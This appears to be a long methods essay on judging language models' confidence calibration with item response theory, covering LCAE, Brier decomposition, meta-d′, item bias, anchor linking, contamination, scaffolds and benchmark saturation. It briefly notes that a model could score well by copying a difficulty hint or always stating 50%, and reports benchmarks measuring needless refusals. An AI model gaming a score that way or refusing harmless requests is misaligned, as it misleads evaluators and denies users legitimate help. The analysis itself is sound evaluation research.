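Chen and colleagues drew 100 text questions at random from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, and gave them to 20 models under five prompts, including a plain prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They then fitted a Rasch model, treating each of the 100 model-prompt combinations as a separate respondent. The second stage used only the plain-prompt results. Each model saw the question and its own first answer, then stated the probability that the answer was wrong.

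They repeated the second stage with two kinds of help. One was a hint giving the item's modelled failure probability, averaged over the evaluated models. The other was an optional reflection step, in which the model could narrow down the diagnoses, check them against the clinical features and list what it was unsure of. The table gives LCAE for the seven most able models.

| Model | Ability | No help | Hint | Reflection | Both |
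|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.45 | 4.13 | 1.59 | 5.87 | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 2.73 | 2.67 | 2.64 | 2.23 |

Across all 20 models, the hint lowered LCAE by 0.672 on average, and the hint with reflection lowered it by 0.829. Reflection alone lowered it by 0.270, which was not statistically significant. The models' ability didn't change significantly in any condition.

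### How much the hint gives away

The hint and the target both come from the same difficulty estimate, b, so in a Rasch model they put the 100 questions in the same order. An AI model could therefore get a good LCAE by copying the hint. For example, if the hint gives a failure probability of 0.6 on an item where the AI model's own modelled probability is 0.4, copying the hint scores 0.75, while the best possible score is 0.67. The 20-percentage-point error worsens the score by only 0.08.

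Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the hint may introduce bias because it comes from the models under evaluation. The results support their conclusion that self-assessment is more sensitive to outside information about difficulty than to reflection, but a lower LCAE is weak evidence that the models became better at judging themselves. It would help to know what score a model would get by simply repeating the hint, and whether the hint also improves the log loss against real outcomes. Shuffling the hints among the questions would show whether any mention of failure rates makes the models more cautious.

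Gemini 2.5 Pro also accounts for 71% of the total drop among the seven models in the table. The other six improved by 0.18 on average. The significance test used ranks, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on one model, although its size might.

Gemini's score of 4.13 probably comes from stated failure probabilities at or very near zero. If every stated probability had been 1%, a score of 4.13 would have required a modelled failure rate of about 90%, which is implausible for the second most able model. The formula gives an infinite loss when the stated probability is exactly 0, so software has to substitute a small number, and the choice of number greatly affects the score. On an item with a modelled failure probability of 0.3, a stated 0 gives a loss of 2.1 if the substitute is 0.001 and 4.8 if it is 0.0000001.

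The 100 respondents are not independent either, because five prompts to one model all draw on the same knowledge. If results from the same model had a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for families of related models would make the 100 respondents equivalent to only 24 independent ones. The best-case standard error of an item's difficulty would then rise from 0.20 to 0.41.

Each model also contributed five of the 100 rows used to calculate its own target. Bao and colleagues avoided this overlap by leaving the tested model out of their difficulty measure. To do the same here, a tester would have to leave out the model's rows for all five prompts.

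### What LCAE rewards

Even a model that states exactly p on every item has an LCAE above zero. Its score is the average of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 if every p is 0.5 and 0.33 if every p is 0.9. This makes scores hard to compare between models of different ability. A model with p = 0.9 throughout that states 0.7 is underconfident by 20 points, yet its score of 0.44 is better than the 0.69 of a perfectly aligned model with p = 0.5 throughout. The solution is to subtract the score each model would get by stating exactly p. The remainder, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when c = p and 0.12 for the underconfident model.

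A model can also guarantee an LCAE of 0.69 by stating 50% on every item, because ln 0.5 then multiplies both p and 1 − p. All 28 scores in the table are worse. This assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. In base 2 the constant answer would score 1, which is still better than all seven models' scores without help. I take the models' worse scores as a sign of extreme confidence on at least some questions, since a few near-certain answers can dominate a logarithmic score.

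Subtracting the minimum doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that LCAE penalises real self-knowledge. IRT gives the same p to every model with the same θ, but those models may pass different items. Suppose p = 0.5 throughout and a model knows which half of the items it will pass. It states 0.99 on those and 0.01 on the rest. Its LCAE is

−0.5 ln 0.99 − 0.5 ln 0.01 ≈ 2.31

which is far worse than the 0.69 for always saying 0.5. Against the outcomes, the order reverses.

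| What the model states when p = 0.5 throughout | LCAE | Log loss against outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Its own true chance on each item | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 on items it passes, 0.01 on the rest | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The middle row more realistically assumes that the model's own chances vary around p with a standard deviation of one logit, perhaps because it knows some topics better than other models of the same ability do. Stating those chances exactly is the best any model could do, yet LCAE ranks that below giving a constant answer.

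### Modelled p as a baseline

How much this matters depends on how well models can predict their own success, beyond knowing what is hard for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models of similar accuracy disagreed about an item, the more confident one was hardly more likely to do better. Mathematics was only an apparent exception, because reasoning models were solving the problems while deciding whether they could.

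They also asked one or two models per benchmark the same question 20 times and compared the share of yes answers with the consensus of all the models. The consensus predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases and about equally well in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUC was 0.75 for the consensus and 0.62 for the model's own answers. The comparison somewhat favours the consensus, because averaging over many models removes quirks that remain when one model answers repeatedly. But a tester can do the same averaging, so the consensus is a fair standard for judging a model.

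*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found no advantage for models predicting their own correctness. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, which the paper attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the answers. Llama still had no advantage when the predicting model saw only the question.

Models show small signs of item-level self-knowledge. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models were slightly more confident about obscure subjects when they knew the particular fact, but knowing it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from a record of a model's past successes on similar tasks where it stated a similar confidence. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the two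 models' errors differed. A modelled p would also mislead on those items.

For most probes, p is better as a baseline than as a target. The tester scores both c and p against the outcomes and checks whether c does better. With five equal strata from 0.1 to 0.9, an accurate p has an expected Brier score of 0.17. If a model's confidence scores 0.15, it contains information about individual items that ability and difficulty don't capture. If it scores 0.20, the model's user would be better off with the IRT prediction. With 100 items and a typical difference of 0.2 between c and p, the standard error of the difference in Brier scores is about 0.02, so a lead of 0.02 is weak evidence.

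This comparison is fair only if the tester estimates θ from separate items and takes the item difficulties from other models. Stated confidence can also easily outscore an inaccurate p, so the tester should first check that p matches the success rates in the strata.

Modelled p can serve as a target for confidence on each item when nothing beyond ability and difficulty could help predict the outcome. LifeEval comes close to this case, because no model can know when an unnamed person will die, and the life tables give the true chance that a guess is right. Otherwise, comparing confidence with p item by item is misleading, but the average p in a stratum is still a reasonable target for the model's average confidence there, provided that observed accuracy agrees with it.

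### The Murphy decomposition

A Brier score of 0.20 could come from confidence that is too high throughout or from confidence that doesn't separate easy items from hard ones. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 tells these apart. Group the items by stated confidence, and let ȳ be the overall success rate. Then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(accₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is the calibration error, the squared distance between confidence and accuracy in each group. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates are from the average. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. The final term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall success rate. The equation is exact if every item in a group has the same stated confidence, and approximate if the groups are wider bins.

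The agent in the earlier example stated 0.9 on 40 tasks and passed 70% of them, then stated 0.3 on another 60 and passed 40%. Its overall success rate is 0.52.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.0220 | 0.0216 | 0.2496 | 0.2500 |
| 0.7 and 0.4, same sorting | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.2496 | 0.2280 |
| 0.52 on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.2496 |

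The agent scored no better than a constant forecast of 0.52 because its calibration error almost exactly cancels its resolution. A simple correction of the stated numbers can remove calibration error, but it can't create resolution.

Resolution also depends on the mix of difficulties. If items are split equally among five strata, with probabilities of a correct answer evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, a model that recognises only each item's stratum has a resolution of 0.08. Only resolution above 0.08 is evidence of knowledge about particular items.

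Some recent models have almost no resolution on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on attributing answers to authors by age. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, so these models were on average more confident when they were wrong.

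### Effort ratings as an alternative to confidence

Testers may get more resolution by asking models to rate effort rather than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort and ability. They rescaled the ratings to probabilities of success and applied the Murphy decomposition. Averaged over the models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on both the standard and the hard tasks. Ability came second overall. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration error.

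The finding about resolution is more convincing because resolution depends mainly on how the ratings sort the answers, while calibration error depends on how the ratings are rescaled. Rescaling turns an effort rating of 3 out of 10 into a 70% chance of success, but the rating was not an estimate of that chance. Ratings near the average success rate will also look well calibrated whatever they mean. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this with pleasantness, another rating, which had a low calibration error only because its values were close to the mean.

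Effort ratings were most useful on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more often the better predictors on factual recall. The effort ratings may reflect more than a task's general difficulty, because larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings mostly kept their predictive value after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of difficulty.

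These ratings came after the answer. In a separate experiment, models reflected before answering and could decline a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 28.2% when it had to answer everything. On the questions it chose to answer, its accuracy was 35.2% after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. The two kinds of reflection gave nearly the same result for GPT-5.2 mini, and reflecting on confidence worked slightly better for Llama 3.3 70B. A tester could easily add an effort question to a calibration probe, but it shouldn't replace stated confidence, which the probe is meant to test.

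### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The meta-d′ method, which corrects for performance on two-choice tasks, starts by measuring d′. Take the task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Call a "positive" answer to a positive sentence a hit and a "positive" answer to a negative sentence a false alarm. Task performance is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 give a d′ of about 2.

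The theory assumes that each sentence produces internal evidence, which follows one bell curve for positive sentences and another for negative ones. The centres of the curves are d′ apart. The model answers according to which side of a cut-off the evidence falls on, and an ideal observer bases its confidence on the evidence's distance from that cut-off. For an unbiased ideal observer, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.66 if d′ is 1 and 0.80 if d′ is 2. Comparing only the AUCs would therefore suggest that the observer with the higher d′ is better at judging its own answers, although both use all the evidence they have.

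The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's own d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and the ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can also exceed 1, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, interpret as a sign that confidence draws on information that the answer didn't use, as might happen if a model detected a mistake after answering.

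When Servajean and Servajean compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp across tasks, each model's AUC changed but its M-ratio didn't differ significantly. The apparent changes in self-knowledge were therefore probably changes in task performance. They caution, though, that recent work has challenged the view that M-ratio is fully independent of task performance and overall confidence.

The M-ratio also doesn't measure confidence calibration. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is hugely overconfident about the wrong ones. The M-ratio also adjusts for overall performance on a task, but not for the difficulty of each item, so it can't replace the comparison with modelled p.

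### Why one paper withdrew its M-ratios

Open-ended questions have no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) originally solved this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Cacioli used 224,000 answers that four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to factual questions, and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens instead of a stated figure.

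Cacioli later withdrew the M-ratio results. With correctness in that role, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining differences between models closely followed whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.95).

The replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

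I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H is the entropy of the outcomes, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces it. The agent with 100 tasks scores 0.06, because outcomes with success rates of 0.7 and 0.4 are only slightly easier to predict than outcomes with an overall rate of 0.52. It would score the same whether it stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.4, so this measure also ignores calibration. But it works for any question that a tester can mark right or wrong. On one set of trivia questions, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. The four models ranked in the same order by how much their accuracy improved when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident.

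Correcting the automatic grader changed the results again. It had often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence, and a comparison with human markers showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli's fix closed only about half of the gap between the grader's accuracy figures and the human markers', but it raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 43% to 56%. Mistral's confidence, previously the most informative of the four models', dropped to third. An earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set. In a later check, 18% of the answers that the improved grader still rejected were correct.

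## Comparing models that answer the same or different items

To compare how well two models' confidence is calibrated, a tester can either give both models the same items or choose items for each model so that both have the same spread of success probabilities. These two designs can rank the models in opposite orders.

### Same items or same success probabilities

Suppose a weaker model has an ability of 0, a stronger model has an ability of 2, and every item follows the Rasch model. Three items have difficulties of −0.85, 0 and 0.85. The weaker model passes them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and states confidences of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. The stronger model passes them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.76, and states a confidence of 0.85 on every item. To give the stronger model the same chances of passing as the weaker one, the tester gives it three other items, each two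 units harder than the corresponding original.

| | Success rate | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Expected Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, shared items | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.235 |
| Stronger model, shared items | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.119 |
| Stronger model, matched items | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 | 0.373 |

The stronger model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average on the shared items, but on the matched items it is overconfident by 35 points, more than three times as much as the weaker model.

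Giving both models the same items keeps the wording, subject, format and answer keys constant. This suits a buyer who wants to know which model's confidence to trust on a particular kind of work. But the items are easier for one model than for the other, so the hard-easy effect alone can produce a difference in calibration. Brier scores are especially hard to compare. Even if both models were perfectly calibrated on each shared item, the weaker model would score 0.22 and the stronger 0.11, because the stronger model's results are more predictable.

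Matching the success probabilities removes that advantage and shows which model's confidence more closely tracks its own probability of success. But the items differ in more than difficulty. The stronger model's harder items may come from other subjects or more often have incorrect answer keys.

With enough budget, the tester can run both models on all six items and report both comparisons. This works less well when the models differ more in ability. Here, the weaker model already has only a 5% chance of answering the hardest item correctly.

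### How plain averages mislead

Matching models by average score instead of estimated ability can pair models of very different ability when they attempt different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example. One system has an ability of 2.0 and attempts only items of difficulty 1.0. Another has an ability of −0.5 and attempts only items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so both pass about 73% of them, although their abilities are 2.5 units apart.

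Comparing the systems' confidence is fair here because they happen to have the same probability of answering correctly. It would be a mistake to conclude that they are equally able and then give them the same probe.

Kang also simulated tables of results with missing entries. In one, eight cybersecurity products faced six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best faced mostly hard ones. The products' raw average scores had a rank correlation of 0.809 with their true abilities, while a two-parameter IRT model ranked all eight in the correct order.

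A larger simulation varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty. When which results were missing depended on difficulty, the rank correlation for plain averages fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of results missing and difficulties spread over five units. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The rank correlation for the IRT fit was at least 0.993 in every case.

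Kang simulated all of these data with the same two-parameter formula that the fit assumes, using at least 100 trials for every pair of system and item. The near-perfect IRT results therefore show how well IRT works when the formula is right and data are plentiful. Jiang and colleagues found much less reliable fits in harder conditions. The finding that plain averages fail is more dependable, since it follows from arithmetic whenever some models skip the hard items.

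### Putting separate item sets on one scale

If both item sets come from a single bank with one set of fitted parameters, the two models' abilities are comparable. If the parameters come from two separate fits, each using responses from a different group of models, each fit probably set its own group's average ability to zero, so an ability of 1 means different things in each.

Anchor items, which both groups answer, connect the scales. Mean-sigma linking does this with the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the anchors' difficulties. It assumes that a straight line converts the new scale into the old one:

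θ_old = αθ_new + β

b_old = αb_new + β

a_old = a_new/α

The anchors supply the two constants:

α = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

β = mean(b_old) − α · mean(b_new)

The table applies this to three anchors. The last column shows the case where the third anchor has leaked into the new models' training data, so it looks one unit easier for them than it should.

| | Old scale | New scale | New scale, third anchor leaked |
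|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of anchor 1 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Difficulty of anchor 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty of anchor 3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| α | – | 1.25 | 2.40 |
| β | – | 1.63 | 3.00 |
| Old-scale value of a new ability of 0.4 | – | 2.13 | 3.96 |

The anchors have lower difficulties on the new scale because the new group is stronger on average. Without the leak, a model at 0.4 on the new scale converts to 2.13 on the old one. The leak adds more than 1.8 units to that model's ability because the formula treats the easier anchor as evidence of stronger models and also stretches the scale.

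Three anchors are far too few in practice. With Rasch items, α stays at 1 and only the shift β needs estimating, so the same leak would add a third of a unit with three anchors and about 0.03 with 30. More anchors also reduce random error. If each anchor's difficulty is estimated from 20 independent models in each group, the best-case standard error of the shift is about 0.12 with 30 anchors.

The tester can also keep the anchors' old parameters fixed while fitting the new items and abilities, which puts the new estimates on the old scale without a conversion. A leaked anchor still biases these estimates, and it is easier to overlook because the tester doesn't re-estimate its difficulty. With separate fits, the tester can plot the two sets of difficulties against each other and look for anchors far from the line.

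Models that appear in both groups can also connect the scales, as long as the scoring is the same. The 22 models shared by Takayama and Shimizu's two leaderboards would have been a poor link, because the leaderboards scored answers differently.

### Testing whether an item favours one group

Linking assumes that an anchor item is equally hard for both groups. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A difference in pass rates isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may be better overall.

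One test fits the item separately in each group, puts both difficulties on one scale with the help of other anchors, and divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.2 for 30 models from one family and 1.4 for 20 models from another. In the best case, the standard errors are 0.37 and 0.45, so z is about −2.1, which is barely significant. But with groups this small, a difference must be at least 1.6 logits for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tester checks 1,000 sound items, about 50 will fail by chance, so the threshold needs a correction for multiple tests.

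This test finds items that are uniformly harder for one group. An item can also have a different slope in each group, so that it favours one group among weak models and the other among strong ones. Logistic regression can detect both patterns. With G equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the tester fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

If β₂ differs from zero while β₃ doesn't, the item is uniformly harder or easier for that group. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

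Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to test translated questions. They gave about 100 language models the same items in several languages and fitted a Rasch model for each language. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. After correcting for the overall difference from English, they tested each remaining item and traced the changes in difficulty to particular items rather than to whole languages. In MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, some items kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, and others moved across almost the whole ranking. The test may flag too many items if many of the models are related, because the standard errors would then be too small.

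Difficulty still carried over between languages much better than discrimination did. In two-parameter fits to MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who translates a probe can therefore partly trust the original difficulty ranking, but should re-estimate discrimination.

### Model families

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured differential item functioning (DIF) across the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They used five benchmarks, each with results from between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They split the models in half by publisher, so that no model was scored on items chosen using results from the same publisher's models.

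Zheng and Yang used one half of the models to find the 50% of items that varied least between families, after adjusting for differences in ability. They rescored the other half of the models on those items, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. For comparison, they also rescored the models on random sets of items with the same length and mix of topics and difficulties. The table gives the share of near ties that changed order, where a near tie is two models from different families within one percentage point of each other. The last column gives the number of ability dimensions that best predicted held-out results in each half.

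| Benchmark | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 64 and 32 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 128 and 128 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 128 and 128 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 16 and 64 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | 8 and 8 |

Overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's τ between 0.900 and 0.948. On four benchmarks, though, models with nearly equal scores switched order far more often than they did on random items. No model family gained consistently, so a tester can't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount for Llama or Qwen.

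Differences between families explain only part of this, because near ties within a family also reversed about 10 points more often than they did on random items in those four benchmarks. Near ties between families reversed a further 7 to 18 points more often.

Zheng and Yang studied accuracy rather than confidence. But the signed gap is calculated from both, so a one-point difference between a Qwen model's gap and a Llama model's could just as easily depend on which items the tester picked.

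A check of overall scores can also miss differences between model families. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the equation for estimating ability makes a model's predicted and observed totals agree, so this agreement isn't evidence that families behave alike. The tester has to check individual items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) does this without defining groups in advance. It gives each model and item a position in a shared space, and the distance between them affects the Rasch logit.

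### Leaked items and tools

The same tests apply to training-data contamination. The tester compares models whose training data end before an item was published with later models of the same ability. Suppose a leaked item has a difficulty of 1 for the earlier models and −1 for the later ones. A later model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of passing it, but a bank fitted to the earlier models predicts 27%. If the model states 73%, it looks 46 points overconfident compared with the bank's prediction, although it is calibrated against the outcomes.

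DIF tests can detect only items that leaked more than the anchors did. If a whole benchmark leaks, all its items become easier and later models look more able, so the anchors need to include items that the developers can't have trained on, such as private or newly written ones. A significant result also doesn't prove a leak, because newer models may have improved more at some topics than at others.

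Tools cause a similar problem. A model with an ability of 0 would pass half of a set of items that all have a difficulty of 0. If a code interpreter added three logits on the 20% of items that involve heavy calculation, and nothing on the rest, the model would pass 95% of the calculation items and still half of the others, or 59% overall. A single ability estimate would predict 59% on every item, which is 36 points too low for the calculation items and nine points too high for the others.

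The extra successes are real, so the tester has no reason to drop those items. It is better to treat the model with and without tools as two separate respondents, and to choose anchors that the tools don't affect.

### One ability or several

Tool access that helps with only some items gives a model two abilities. The two-parameter formula extends to this case:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here d sets the difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ measure how much the item depends on each ability. Suppose one model has abilities of 2 and 0, and another has 0 and 2. On a test that draws equally on both abilities, the models score about the same, and a single scale might place both at 1. On an item that depends only on the first ability, with a₁ = 1 and d = 1, the single scale predicts a 0.5 chance of a correct answer for both models. Their real chances are 0.73 and 0.27. If each model states its real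 chance as its confidence, the first looks 23 points overconfident and the second 23 points underconfident compared with the single scale's prediction.

A researcher can test whether one dimension is enough by fitting one, then two, then more, and checking whether each addition improves predictions on results left out of the fit. By that standard, one dimension is too few for each of the five benchmarks in Zheng and Yang's study. But their dimensions are used for prediction, so a benchmark that needs 128 of them doesn't necessarily test 128 recognisable skills.

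*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits several abilities to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method had no information about what each benchmark was for, and it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two. Ai2 had chosen ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, which makes this split less surprising. The result doesn't show that a single reasoning scale would serve law and algebra equally well.

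BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark, but its scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. Scores on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts mostly followed safety, while scores on its harmless prompts, which test for needless refusals, mostly followed reasoning. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to which ability estimate a tester should use for its items.

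In a 2026 study with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether safety is a single ability. They fitted a separate scale to each of eight benchmarks, using up to 192 models, then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities in the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). An average of these benchmarks would hide that trade-off. The researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors.

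Tests can be short even when each benchmark has its own scale. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items per benchmark estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, while using 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items, random selection estimated the scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

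A calibration probe needs a separate θ for each domain when a shared θ gives the wrong success probabilities in some domains. To check whether it does, the tester can estimate the model's ability from about 20 well-matched items in each domain. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, a difference of more than about 0.8 between two domains is unlikely to be chance. If a smaller difference would still move the strata too far, the tester needs more items to detect it.

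Even when abilities in two domains correlate strongly across models, predicting one from the other can be imprecise for a single model. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, among the strongest in the study. If abilities on each have a standard deviation of one logit, predicting one from the other has a typical error of about 0.46 logits. With a = 1, that error shifts an item's predicted probability from 50% to about 61% or 39%. For a probe that covers only one domain, it is safest to estimate θ from items in that domain.

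### Separating the model from its scaffold

The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an agent's ability partly reflects its scaffold. If two models run in different scaffolds, a tester can't tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference in confidence or success. The simplest solution is to run both models in the same scaffold. Published results rarely allow this, because few combinations of model and scaffold appear on more than one leaderboard.

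Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts. For model m, scaffold s and task j, the success probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − bⱼ)))

They fitted this formula to four coding benchmarks together. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ability of 2.61, and the scaffolds Claude Code and ForgeCode had abilities of −0.71 and 0.77. On a task of average difficulty for GSO, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the formula gives Opus a 27% chance of success with Claude Code and a 62% chance with ForgeCode. Estimates for individual scaffolds can be poor because 46 of the 72 occurred only once in the data.

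Ge and colleagues tested the formula on randomly held-out results. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.939, compared with 0.945 for an oracle also trained on those results. For new combinations of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared separately, the formula's AUC was 0.930 and the oracle's was 0.949. A baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task reached 0.852.

These figures are encouraging, but the tasks were already in the training data, so the test was much easier than predicting difficulty from task features. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee accurate success probabilities for any one agent.

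The error in ability is more relevant to a probe. For 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the sum of the two parts missed the agent's full-benchmark ability by 0.79 logits on average. With an error of that size, a task chosen to give the agent a 50% chance of success could easily have a true success probability of 0.31 or 0.69. This estimate is too inaccurate for assigning tasks to strata, but it is accurate enough to start an adaptive test, since random testing took about ten tasks to become equally accurate. By about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer made much difference.

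The formula also assumes that a scaffold helps every model by the same number of logits. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. A model trained to use one set of tools may gain far more from them than a rival does. The tester should then give that combination of model and scaffold its own θ, estimated from its own results.

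## Keeping the item bank informative as models improve

A probe that fits one model can be too easy for the next. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on five items, each with a discrimination of 1. The table shows how two stronger successors perform on the same items.

| | b = 3.20 | b = 1.85 | b = 1.00 | b = 0.15 | b = −1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
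| Original model, θ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Successor, θ = 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Later successor, θ = 4 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first successor passes even the hardest item a third of the time, so the tester can no longer check its confidence on work it will almost certainly fail. If the original model and this successor both state 80% confidence on every item, the signed gap still falls from +0.30 to +0.06.

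A tester who watches only the standard error of θ could easily miss this, because the five items still supply 0.70 units of information about the successor's ability, compared with 0.85 for the original model.

Some of the old items are still useful in easier strata. For the successor, the item at 3.20 suits the 0.3 stratum, the one at 1.85 suits 0.7, and the one at 0.15 suits 0.9. But the tester needs new items near 4.70 and 2.50 for the 0.1 and 0.5 strata. A probe of 500 items with five equal strata therefore needs about 200 new items for every 1.5-logit rise in ability.

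### How fast two benchmarks ran out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model scored 6.25% when Epoch announced the set in July 2025, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on version 2 of the problem set. The highest result is 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, in a run that started on 29 September, which LLM Reference lists from Epoch's data.

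If all the problems were Rasch items of equal difficulty, going from 6.25% to 98% would require ability to rise by 6.6 logits. Over about 14 months, that is roughly 1.5 logits every three months. The estimate is crude because the problem set changed and the runs used different settings, but a probe built on these problems would have needed new hard items several times a year.

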